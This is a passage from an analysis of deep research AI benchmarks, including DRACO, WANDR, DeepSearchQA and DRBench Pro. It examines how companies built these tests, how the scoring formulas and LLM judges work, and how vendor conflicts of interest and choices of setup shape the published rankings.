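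Unlike outside researchers, companies can also supply a large record of what people ask a research product and whether they like the answers. Perplexity sampled the tasks for *DRACO* from tens of millions of requests to its Deep Research product. It released the benchmark in February 2026 with an upgrade to that product (Çıtak, 2026).

### How Perplexity turned requests into tasks

Perplexity's researchers made the 100 DRACO tasks in five steps:

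1. They sampled 1,000 English requests from September and October 2025. To find hard ones, they looked for users who had reacted badly to an answer or given it a thumbs-down.
2. A language model removed personal information and ambiguity. No person saw the original requests.
3. A model added details, such as the user's profession and the format of the report, and widened the scope. A question about executive pay at Google might become one about Google, Meta and Apple.
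4. A model kept the tasks that were difficult, limited in scope and possible to grade objectively.
5. The researchers drew 100 tasks to match the mix of subjects on Perplexity, and in-house experts reviewed them.

The first step probably made the test harder for Perplexity than for its competitors, because it selected requests that Perplexity's product had handled badly. The third step may have helped Perplexity, because the researchers decided which details to add by studying the requests its product handled well. Outsiders can't measure either effect, since the original requests are private.

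Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and then Perplexity ran the task on its own product. About 45% of tasks went back to the first expert for revision because the product scored above 90%. This step put Perplexity at a disadvantage, because a competitor's high score did not trigger a revision.

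### Weights and penalties

The average task has 39 criteria, and about half of them check facts. The rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Of the 3,934 criteria in total, 415 describe faults and have negative weights.

An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score follows the rubric formula from the first section, except that a negative result counts as zero.

Penalties outside medicine are typically 10 to 25 points, but a report loses 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and can lose 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. Suppose a medical rubric has 150 positive points and a report earns 120 of them, or 80%. One piece of harmful guidance would reduce the score to 70/150, or 47%. A 500-point penalty would reduce it to zero, even if the report had earned all 150 points.

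### Results with three judges

Perplexity tested its own product through the service its customers use, and OpenAI's and Google's products through their APIs. Anthropic had no API for its research mode, so Perplexity ran two Claude models with web search and code execution.

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Minutes per task | Input tokens per task |
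|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% | 4.1 | 779,000 |
| Perplexity, Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 43.3% | 70.3% | 7.7 | 769,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% | 3.2 | 691,000 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 316,000 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, o3 | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% | 30.1 | 45,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% | 3.0 | 669,000 |
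| OpenAI Deep Research, o4-mini | 41.9% | 25.3% | 41.7% | 23.7 | 41,000 |

The most informative comparison is between Perplexity's product and Claude Opus 4.6 alone, because both use the same model. They also read similar amounts of text, so Perplexity's harness and search engine probably account for most of its lead. That lead is 10.7 points when Gemini 3 Pro is the judge, 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and 5.4 with Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity used Gemini 3 Pro for its main results, citing an internal study of how well judges agreed with people.

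Only the top four systems kept the same order under all three judges, though Perplexity's researchers report that the order of the systems was stable. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 product beat Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge but lost to it by 9.3 points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge.

They also report that Perplexity led in all ten subject areas, but this counts the better of its two versions in each. The version using Opus 4.6 led its outside competitors in eight. In a category of hard-to-find facts, that version scored 58.1%, behind both Opus 4.6 without Perplexity's system (66.2%) and Gemini Deep Research (62.8%).

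The comparison with OpenAI is the weakest because the two OpenAI versions dated from June 2025, while Perplexity's best entry used a model from February 2026. OpenAI moved its research product to GPT-5.2 that same month, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, so these scores don't measure the product ChatGPT users had soon afterwards.

### Microsoft's higher score on the same test

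In March 2026, Microsoft ranked its own product, Researcher, first on DRACO. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) describes a new feature, Critique, in which one model writes a report and a second reviews and improves it. With GPT-5.2 as judge, Researcher scored 57.4% (according to TechRadar's *When intelligence and trust move together, AI stops being an experiment*), compared with 50.4% for Perplexity.

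Microsoft gives a standard error of 1.9 points for its seven-point lead, so luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. But Microsoft graded only its own reports and copied the other scores from Perplexity's paper. Any difference between the two grading setups would change the gap, and changing the judge alone had moved Perplexity's score by 25 points. The reviewing model also checks drafts for reliable sources, completeness and evidence, which are close to what DRACO rewards, so Critique may help less with work that readers judge by other criteria.

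### WANDR: many records, each with evidence

Perplexity released a second benchmark, WANDR, in July 2026. Its 500 tasks require an agent to collect many records and support them with sources. One task, judging by its file name, asks for former heads of research at drug companies. The agent has to find the companies, identify the people and give evidence for each person.

Perplexity's *WANDR*, the benchmark's code repository, shows how the grading works. The agent saves its records in a file, and the grader then fetches the pages the agent cited. The grader matches different names for the same person or company, removes duplicates, and has an OpenAI model judge the evidence. Because there is no answer key, a correct record that nobody expected can earn credit. Such records were a problem for LiveDRBench.

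Perplexity's own system, Search as Code, came first. Its model writes programs to run its searches. MarkTechPost's *Perplexity AI Releases WANDR* reports scores of 0.363 for soft F1 and 0.133 for the stricter hard F1. F1 is the measure of correctness and completeness that LiveDRBench also uses. Both scores are low, so a user would still have a lot of work to do even with the winning system. The biggest weaknesses were finding the records and giving complete evidence for them.

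The Decoder's *Perplexity's Search as Code lets AI models write their own search pipelines* describes a chart of results on five benchmarks that Perplexity published before it released WANDR. Search as Code led on four and roughly tied with OpenAI on the fifth, and its widest lead was on WANDR. The scores can't show whether Perplexity designed WANDR around its system's strengths or built both for a kind of work that other companies neglect.

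The grader creates a more specific conflict of interest because it fetches cited pages through Perplexity's service. If that service reads pages in Perplexity's index more reliably than other pages, competitors could lose credit for good evidence. The effect may be small, since changing the page reader made almost no difference to DR Tulu's scores. Anyone could test this by replacing the page reader in the public code and regrading the same files.

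### DeepSearchQA: the price of a missing item

Google launched DeepSearchQA in December 2025 alongside a new version of its Gemini Deep Research agent (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). The benchmark has 900 prompts in 17 fields, and many ask for a complete list. One asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. Naming the source and year keeps the correct answer from changing.

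*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) scores answers in two ways. The first counts an answer as fully correct only if it contains every correct item and nothing else. The second is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the answer lists).

One question asks which universities appear in three different QS rankings for 2021. The reference answer is Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

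| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Four of the five | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No |
| All five and one wrong | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | No |
| Four of the five and one wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| Harvard and Yale only | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | No |

On this list, a missing item lowers F1 by 11 points and a wrong extra item lowers it by 9. Either error reduces the strict score to zero. The last row is a real answer that OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* gives as an example of a failure.

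The two scores also reward different behaviour when an agent is unsure whether an item is correct. Adding the item raises the expected F1 if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.8 should include an item it considers 45% likely to be correct, but under strict scoring it should leave that item out.

### Google's results

The table shows part of Google's results. "All items plus extras" means that the answer contained the whole list but also something wrong.

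| System | Fully correct | Nothing correct | All items plus extras | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high effort | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 59.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% | 76.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, o3 | 44.2% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 66.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, o4-mini | 40.4% | 24.2% | 7.8% | 61.8 |
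| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 50.7% | 4.2% | 40.2 |

Gemini Deep Research and GPT-5 Pro effectively tied on fully correct answers, since each figure has a 95% interval of about three points either way. Gemini Deep Research had fewer complete failures, by a margin too large to be luck. Of the next two systems, GPT-5 had more fully correct answers, but Gemini 3 Pro had the higher F1, which is Google's main ranking score.

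Gupta and colleagues conclude that deep research agents outperform reasoning models used on their own. Their table supports this for Google but not for OpenAI, whose two research products did worse than GPT-5. Those products ran on older models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the research harness.

The score for Claude Opus 4.5 is suspiciously low. In DRACO it beat OpenAI's o4-mini product under all three judges, but here it was 16 points behind. The tasks are different, and the search tools may be too, but Gupta and colleagues do not describe the tools in their main text. They call the evaluation independent because Kaggle, a data science platform, carried it out. Google owns Kaggle, and some of the benchmark's authors work there.

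### Parallel's table of 100 questions

Parallel sells web search and research services to software developers. Parallel's *Best deep research APIs in 2026* (2026) compares its service with four competitors on 100 questions from DeepSearchQA and 100 from BrowseComp. The company ran all the tests on August 26 and counted only fully correct answers. The table includes three of Parallel's price tiers.

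| System | DeepSearchQA | Cost per question | BrowseComp | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Ultra4x | 86% | $1.20 | 94% | $1.20 |
| Parallel Ultra2x | 85% | $0.60 | 93% | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | $1.05 | 85% | $0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | $0.12 | 72% | $0.19 |
| Parallel Lite | 76% | $0.005 | 88% | $0.005 |
| Perplexity | 68% | $0.37 | 86% | $0.44 |
| Exa Agent Max | 65% | $1.51 | 78% | $1.04 |

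Parallel leads DeepSearchQA by a single question. With 100 questions, a score of 86% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 79% to 93%. But Parallel's 18-point lead over Perplexity is significant by McNemar's test, however much the two systems' correct answers overlapped. On BrowseComp, Parallel points out that all its listed tiers beat every competitor, but its Lite tier leads Perplexity by only two questions.

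Gemini scored 72% on BrowseComp, but its developer reported 85.9% for the same model. Sampling error doesn't explain this gap either, because nearly 14 points is about four standard errors. The tools or settings were probably different.

Parallel set out to test the product that each company offers for deep research. For Google it chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, although Google had been selling Deep Research Max since April. LLM Reference's *Gemini Deep Research Max Preview* lists that product at 93.3 on DeepSearchQA. The figure comes from Google's chart, where it isn't labeled as F1 or as the share of fully correct answers. The two measures differed by 16 points for Google's earlier agent, so it's unclear whether 93.3 is better than Parallel's 86%.

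### How much a competitor's settings can change

A company's choice of which competitor product to test can change the competitor's score more than a real improvement would. In an earlier Parallel table, Perplexity scored 28% on DeepSearchQA because Parallel tested Sonar Pro, one of Perplexity's search models. In August, another Perplexity configuration scored 68%. In Perplexity's own chart, Search as Code came first on the same benchmark, ahead of Parallel.

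Google's launch of Deep Research Max shows the same problem. In Google's BrowseComp comparison, its own agent scores 85.9%, GPT-5.4 scores 58.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 45.1% (The Rundown AI, 2026). The Decoder points out that OpenAI reports 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic about 84% for Opus 4.6. With each company's own score, Google's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 27 points to about three. Google also left out GPT-5.4 Pro, for which OpenAI reports 89.3%.

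Google ran the competing models through public APIs but ran its own agent in a harness it had built for research. Using public APIs is a reasonable way to learn what an ordinary developer would get, but the difference in setup makes the results a poor basis for saying that one system is more capable.

The table compares what three of the publications disclose about their main choices.

| Choice | DRACO | DeepSearchQA | Parallel's table |
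|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Perplexity requests; originals private | Expert annotators, using various sources | Two public benchmarks; selection of the 100 questions not explained |
| Filtering | Each step, with the share of rubrics sent back | Review process, but not the number of prompts removed | Same questions for every system |
| Competitors' settings | Model versions, tools and Claude's prompts | Model names and some effort levels | Names of configurations |
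| Judge | Three models with their settings | Gemini 2.5 Flash and its prompt | Not named |
| Date of the run | Not given | Not given | August 26, 2026 |

DRACO discloses the most, which is why its weaknesses are easier to find than Parallel's.

### Has anyone independent checked the rankings?

No independent group appears to have rerun the full DRACO or WANDR comparison. Microsoft's DRACO result displaced Perplexity from first place, but Microsoft was promoting its own product.

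OpenRouter's tests on DeepSearchQA are the closest thing to an outside check on Parallel's ranking, because OpenRouter resells many companies' services and so has less reason to favour one of them. As in its BrowseComp test, it ran each model with several search providers. The table shows the results with a limit of 25 search turns.

| Model | Parallel | Perplexity | Exa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
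| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 73.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.0% | 69.0% | 60.0% |

Parallel's and Perplexity's search engines tied when used with the two strongest models. Perplexity's was ahead with the two cheaper models, although some of those runs used only 100 questions. Parallel's 18-point lead in its own table therefore probably doesn't come from a better search engine. With Opus 5, a question cost $3.32 using Parallel's search and $1.69 using Perplexity's.

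This doesn't overturn Parallel's ranking, because OpenRouter tested search engines rather than finished products. Its agents saw only extracts from search results and couldn't open full pages. Parallel's service may have a better model or harness than the Perplexity configuration it competed against, and OpenRouter's test wouldn't measure that.

OpenRouter's August tests also give some outside support to Perplexity's claim to be good at broad collection tasks. On WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents fill in large tables, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search had the best result, scoring 84.0% on the items in the tables.

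### The case for company benchmarks

The companies can reply that they have published what others need to disprove their claims. DRACO's tasks and rubrics are public, as are DeepSearchQA's questions and WANDR's tasks and grading code. Microsoft was able to challenge Perplexity within two months because Perplexity had released everything needed to grade a new system. Without these companies, there would also be no public test based on requests to a working research product.

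Checking the results can still be expensive when the tasks are public. A full WANDR run sends all the tasks to six companies' services, and Perplexity warns that the bill can be very high. Publishing the tasks also lets developers tune their systems to the test and lets agents find the answers online.

Parallel tells readers that it is biased and advises them to test the services on 30 to 50 of their own questions. These are the most relevant questions for a buyer, and using them means the vendor doesn't choose the tasks. But with 40 questions and a score near 80%, the standard error is about 6 points, so the test can rule out a poor product but will rarely show which of two good ones is better.

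## DRBench Pro: products, models with built-in search and a fixed harness in one table

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks deep research products alongside models that use their provider's own web search and models in a fixed harness. Researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Tencent built the benchmark. None of the 16 systems they tested is Tencent's, so the company wasn't grading its own product, unlike the companies in the previous section. DRBench Pro measures only how much relevant knowledge a report covers, not how well it reads or whether its citations support its claims.

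### From Wikipedia links to 144 requests

Huang and colleagues picked two Wikipedia articles in each of 24 subject areas. One in the games category is about roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games. They then built a tree of links from each article. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose 50 links from the starting article, up to five from each article those led to, and up to five more from each article at the next level. A full tree has about 1,500 links.

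That is far too much for one report, so Claude also selected three groups of ten first-level articles from each tree. Each group and everything below it became one task, giving 24 × 2 × 3 = 144 tasks.

For each task, Claude wrote a request that describes the general theme without listing the hidden articles. The systems see only this request. The roguelike request is for an account of how the genre came together around 1980 and why its features lasted. Claude also wrote one requirement for every link, using the text of the two linked articles. For example, the report must state that Rogue, the 1980 game that gave the genre its name, inspired the game Hack. Huang and colleagues call each requirement a rubric. There are 44,102 rubrics in all, or about 306 per task, and four in five concern links at the third level.

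### Breadth and depth, worked by hand

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Only "satisfied" counts as covered. The software combines these marks from the bottom of the tree up.

Let x be 1 if a report covers a link and 0 if it doesn't. At the end of a chain, breadth and depth both equal x. Higher up, the formulas are

B = 0.6x + 0.4m

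D = 0.25x + 0.75d(0.75 + 0.25x),

where m is the average breadth of the links directly below and d is a weighted average of their depths. The deepest one gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on. The last bracket in the second formula is a penalty for gaps. If a report skips a link but covers what lies beyond it, the part beyond keeps only three-quarters of its value.

The tree below uses seven of the roguelike links, with invented marks. Dashes show the level.

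| Link leads to | Covered | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | Yes | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.458 = 0.594 |
| – Permadeath (dead characters stay dead) | No | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.563 |
| – – Save scumming (restoring saved games to avoid death) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| – Hack | Yes | 0.6 + 0 = 0.60 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.250 |
| – – Porting (moving a game to other computers) | No | 0 | 0 |
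| Beneath Apple Manor (a game older than Rogue) | No | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.563 |
| – Procedural generation (levels made by software) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

For Rogue, m is the average of 0.40 and 0.60, and d is (0.563 + 0.250/2)/1.5 = 0.458. The breadth of the whole report is the plain average of its two branches, (0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60. Its depth uses the same weights as before, (0.594 + 0.563/2)/1.5 = 0.583. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two,

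√(0.60 × 0.583) = 0.59.

Covering permadeath as well would raise the overall score to 0.69, because that one fact also closes a gap.

A report can score 57 while covering far less than 57% of the facts. Suppose a report covers only the ten first-level links in a task, about 3% of the requirements. Every branch then has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25, and the overall score is 38.7, higher than the averages of four of the 16 systems. If the report also covered every second-level link, about 20% of the requirements in total, it would score 60.6, higher than any system's average. Depth also depends mostly on a report's three best branches, which carry 88% of the weight when there are ten branches.

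Reports with similar overall scores can differ in breadth and depth. On a request about the British television and film producer Lew Grade, Perplexity's product scored 38.8 overall and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 40.3. Perplexity's report scored 27 for breadth and 55 for depth, while Grok's scored 54 for breadth and 30 for depth.

The published overall scores can't be recalculated exactly from the published breadth and depth averages, because Huang and colleagues take the geometric mean of breadth and depth for each task and then average over tasks. If a system scored 20 for breadth and 80 for depth on one task, and the reverse on another, its overall score would be 40, but the geometric mean of its average breadth and depth would be 50. Real differences are much smaller. The geometric mean of Claude Opus 5's averages is 57.33, and its published score is 57.04.

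### Sixteen systems in one ranking

The fixed harness gives every model the same copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026, with one tool to search it and another to open pages. The model splits the request into three parts and researches them in parallel, with at most three searches and twelve page openings for each part. It then checks for gaps, may research one more part, and writes the report. Huang and colleagues built this harness to give models a common search service, not to maximize their scores.

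| System | Group | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Words | Model cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Provider's search | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 | $1.81 |
| Grok 4.5 | Provider's search | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 | $0.23 |
| o3 Deep Research | Product | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 | $2.13 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Fixed harness | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 | 2,302 | $0.44 |
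| GPT-5.6 Sol | Provider's search | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 | $1.30 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Product | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 | $0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Provider's search | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 | $0.17 |
| MiniMax M3 | Fixed harness | 45.34 | 44.34 | 47.55 | 1,995 | $0.06 |
| GLM 5.2 | Fixed harness | 45.34 | 44.61 | 47.09 | 1,599 | $0.08 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Provider's search | 44.76 | 40.86 | 50.24 | 3,049 | $0.05 |
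| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Fixed harness | 42.63 | 41.42 | 45.04 | 1,477 | $0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fixed harness | 39.22 | 36.96 | 43.03 | 1,380 | $0.13 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Provider's search | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 | 3,091 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Fixed harness | 36.10 | 35.37 | 37.94 | 859 | $0.09 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Product | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 | 4,076 | $0.21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Fixed harness | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 | 630 | $0.07 |

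Claude Opus 5 led by six points and came first in 23 of the 24 subject areas. The order below it is less certain. Huang and colleagues made 720 tasks and ran the three products on all of them. When they repeatedly drew sets of 144 tasks, a product's score varied with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so Grok's 1.5-point lead over o3 Deep Research could come from the choice of topics. They graded only one report per system for each task, so the variation between runs is unknown.

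The table lists both a product and a model with built-in search for three companies. OpenAI's product scored 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Perplexity's scored 1.3 points higher than Sonar Reasoning Pro and cost eleven times as much. Alibaba's Qwen Deep Research scored 1.4 points lower than Qwen3.8 Max. Knowing that a system is a product therefore helps very little in predicting its score on this measure, although the models inside these products may differ from the ones listed separately.

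### Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Flash in two setups

Only Qwen3.8 Max appears in two groups. With Alibaba's own web search it ranks 13th, and in the fixed harness it ranks fourth. Someone comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore find it 11 points behind or practically level.

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on a sample of 24 tasks in a second harness, Open Deep Research, made by the software company LangChain. According to LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025), a supervisor divides the request among sub-agents, which each research their own topic and return a cleaned-up summary. The supervisor can send out more sub-agents until it judges that nothing important is missing. A single model call then writes the whole report.

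| | Qwen3.8 Max, provider's search | Qwen3.8 Max, fixed harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash, fixed harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 144 | 144 | 24 | 24 |
| Documents | Live web | Stored Wikipedia | Stored Wikipedia | Live web |
| Searches per report | Not given | 10 | 10 | 134 |
| Words | 3,091 | 2,302 | 1,437 | 7,130 |
| Breadth | 31.1 | 46.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
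| Depth | 44.1 | 50.4 | 46.5 | 63.3 |
| Overall | 36.5 | 47.9 | 45.4 | 57.1 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 11.7 points from the change. If scores on 24 tasks vary about two and a half times as much as scores on 144, the standard error of that gain is around three points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Its score of 57.1 isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 57.04 in the main table, because these 24 tasks were easier for most systems. On the same tasks, Claude scored 58.7, Grok 56.8 and o3 Deep Research 52.2. In Open Deep Research, DeepSeek still came remarkably close to Claude for a model that costs about a cent per report in the fixed harness, though Huang and colleagues don't give a cost for the Open Deep Research runs.

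In each comparison, the model stayed the same while the documents, the search engine, the workflow and the amount of research all changed. The results therefore show that a model's score can change by 11 or 12 points with its setup, but not which of these changes was responsible. FutureSearch's tests of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in products and in a plain agent, had the same limitation. *CORE* kept the documents the same and still found a 10-point difference between harnesses for GPT-5.4.

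Qwen3.8 Max improved when it moved from the live web to stored Wikipedia, and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved when it moved the other way. The type of documents can't explain both gains, and report length can't either, since Qwen's better reports were shorter. But both models improved with a harness that divided the work more elaborately and probably did more research. Open Deep Research made 13 times as many searches as the fixed harness, and Qwen's model costs were five times as high in the fixed harness as with Alibaba's search. Running Open Deep Research with a limit of ten searches would help separate the effect of the workflow from that of the extra research.

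### Wikipedia as both answer key and library

Models in the fixed harness have a built-in advantage because they search only Wikipedia, which is also the source of every requirement. They can hardly open a page from the wrong source. A system that searches the live web may find a better account in a newspaper archive or a scholarly book and get no credit for anything missing from the selected Wikipedia links.

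The size of this advantage is unknown, but it may explain some of Qwen3.8 Max's gain. However, the three highest scores in the main table belong to systems that searched the web, and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved after switching from the stored Wikipedia to the live web, where it may still have read some of the same articles. The o3 Deep Research report on roguelikes covered ten of the twelve requirements that Huang and colleagues chose as an illustration, although it listed only references to Ars Technica, Kill Screen and a magazine for engineers. On a well-documented subject, sources other than Wikipedia evidently contain many of the same facts.

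A direct test would be to run the fixed harness unchanged on the live web, or on a large general collection such as the one in DeepResearchGym. Until then, comparing the seven models in the fixed harness with each other is safer than comparing them with the rest of the table.

Even for those seven, some coverage may come from what the models learned in training, as with other fixed collections. The published results include no run without search, so we can't tell from them how much of each score came from research.

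The requirements also don't fully match the requests. The Lew Grade request is for the bigger picture "rather than just listing his projects", and one on the temperance movement is for an explanation that doesn't list every organisation or figure, but the scoring checks about 300 specific facts. Huang and colleagues rated all 144 requests as good research questions, but they didn't report asking whether a good answer should contain those facts. They describe one of the roguelike requirements, about the numbers software uses to generate game worlds, as an optional extension, so a thoughtful report could reasonably leave it out.

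### Claude as builder and winner

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the links and wrote the requests and requirements, and another Claude model ranked first. The two models might favor the same connections. To check this, Huang and colleagues had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of the tasks from the same starting articles.

| System | Claude-built tasks | Kimi-built tasks | Average rank, Claude-built | Average rank, Kimi-built |
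|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 40.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 34.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The order stayed the same, but Claude's lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Some narrowing is expected because all the scores fell on the new tasks. But the lead also shrank by more than half when Huang and colleagues measured it relative to the spread of scores on each task. With only ten tasks, average ranks of 1.8 and 1.9 are effectively a tie. Claude's lead over Sonar Reasoning Pro seems reliable, but part of its lead over Grok may depend on who built the test.

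### A product that closed the day after its test

The table also mixes generations of models. OpenAI's version of o3 Deep Research dates from June 2025, and OpenAI's *o3-deep-research* lists its knowledge cutoff as June 2024. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in late July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026). Claude's 7.6-point lead is therefore weak evidence that a model with search beats a dedicated research product. The fixed-harness models are also newer than o3. Epoch AI lists release dates of April 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and June 2026 for GLM 5.2.

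Huang and colleagues collected o3 Deep Research's reports on July 21 and 22, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company closed the model to developers on July 23, so others can no longer repeat the run through normal access. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also in the table. On these results, a developer who switches would lose a little coverage, perhaps none given the noise, and pay about 40% less per report.

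### Do longer reports simply cover more?

Among the seven models in the fixed harness, those that wrote longer reports scored higher, apart from a tie between MiniMax M3 and GLM 5.2. Qwen3.8 Max wrote the longest reports and scored highest, and Gemma 4 31B wrote the shortest and scored lowest. The pattern is much weaker among the systems that searched the web. Grok 4.5 came second overall with 1,732 words, while Perplexity's product wrote 8,987 words and scored five points less. At 250 words a minute, Grok's report takes about seven minutes to read and Perplexity's about 36.

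To test the effect of length, Huang and colleagues reran the seven fixed-harness models on 24 tasks and asked for 1,200 words.

| Model | Original score | Score with 1,200-word target | Original words | Words with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.1 | 43.3 | 2,252 | 1,198 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 1,622 | 1,496 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 1,899 | 1,350 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.2 | 38.2 | 1,448 | 1,225 |
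| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 38.1 | 1,308 | 1,239 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 35.8 | 33.4 | 878 | 1,163 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.1 | 34.0 | 643 | 1,035 |

The gap between the best and worst scores fell from 17.0 points to 10.9. Huang and colleagues point out that Qwen3.8 Max still beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5.2 points when both wrote about 1,200 words, but its lead had been 12.3 points before. Length seems to account for a substantial part of the original differences, but not all. GLM's first place under the length target is doubtful, because it overshot the target more than any other model. Nobody has run the products or the models with built-in search under the same target.

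More research and a longer report don't guarantee a better score. On a request about the restaurant chain Horn & Hardart, GLM 5.2 used twice as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Flash and wrote a longer report (2,214 words versus 1,372), but scored lower (29.2 versus 45.5).

Because the fixed harness records everything a model retrieves, Huang and colleagues could also check where coverage was lost. On 24 tasks, the reports failed to fully cover 47% of the requirements that the retrieved material had covered. The older Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved material with a breadth of 52.9, compared with 49.4 for Qwen3.8 Max, but its reports kept only 33.8, compared with 44.4. Its weakness was therefore in selecting and writing, not in searching, and its very short reports are a likely reason. In BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, where an answer needs only one fact rather than the hundreds a report needs, most failures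 came from not finding the right documents.

### Agreement with people

Ten people with doctoral-level training marked 3,695 requirements from 12 reports. Two of them marked each requirement independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks agreed with the final human marks at a macro-F1 of 0.893. Macro-F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for "covered" and "not covered", so a judge can't do well just by choosing the more common mark. An LLM judge grades small factual questions fairly reliably here, as with the table cells in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*.

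In a separate check of whether the breadth and depth formulas capture anything readers recognise, three people with the same level of training rated six reports for each of 12 tasks. The overall score had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with their ratings of overall quality, which means it ordered about 13 of the 15 possible pairs of reports as they did. Counting covered requirements reached only 0.51, or about 11 pairs. This is good evidence for using the tree structure, but the six systems in the check included none of the top four in the main table.

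Huang and colleagues also raised and lowered each of the four settings in the formulas. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.997 for breadth and 0.976 for depth, so the exact values of these settings matter little. The test could not show the effect of larger choices, such as using Wikipedia or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the covered facts stayed the same.

Others may already be unable to use the original judge. Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, and the tracking page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists December 1 as the model's shutdown date. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a possible replacement because its macro-F1 against the human marks was 0.865 and anyone can keep a copy of its weights. Huang and colleagues published no ranking with DeepSeek as the judge, so someone would have to regrade all 2,304 reports to learn whether the ranking would change.
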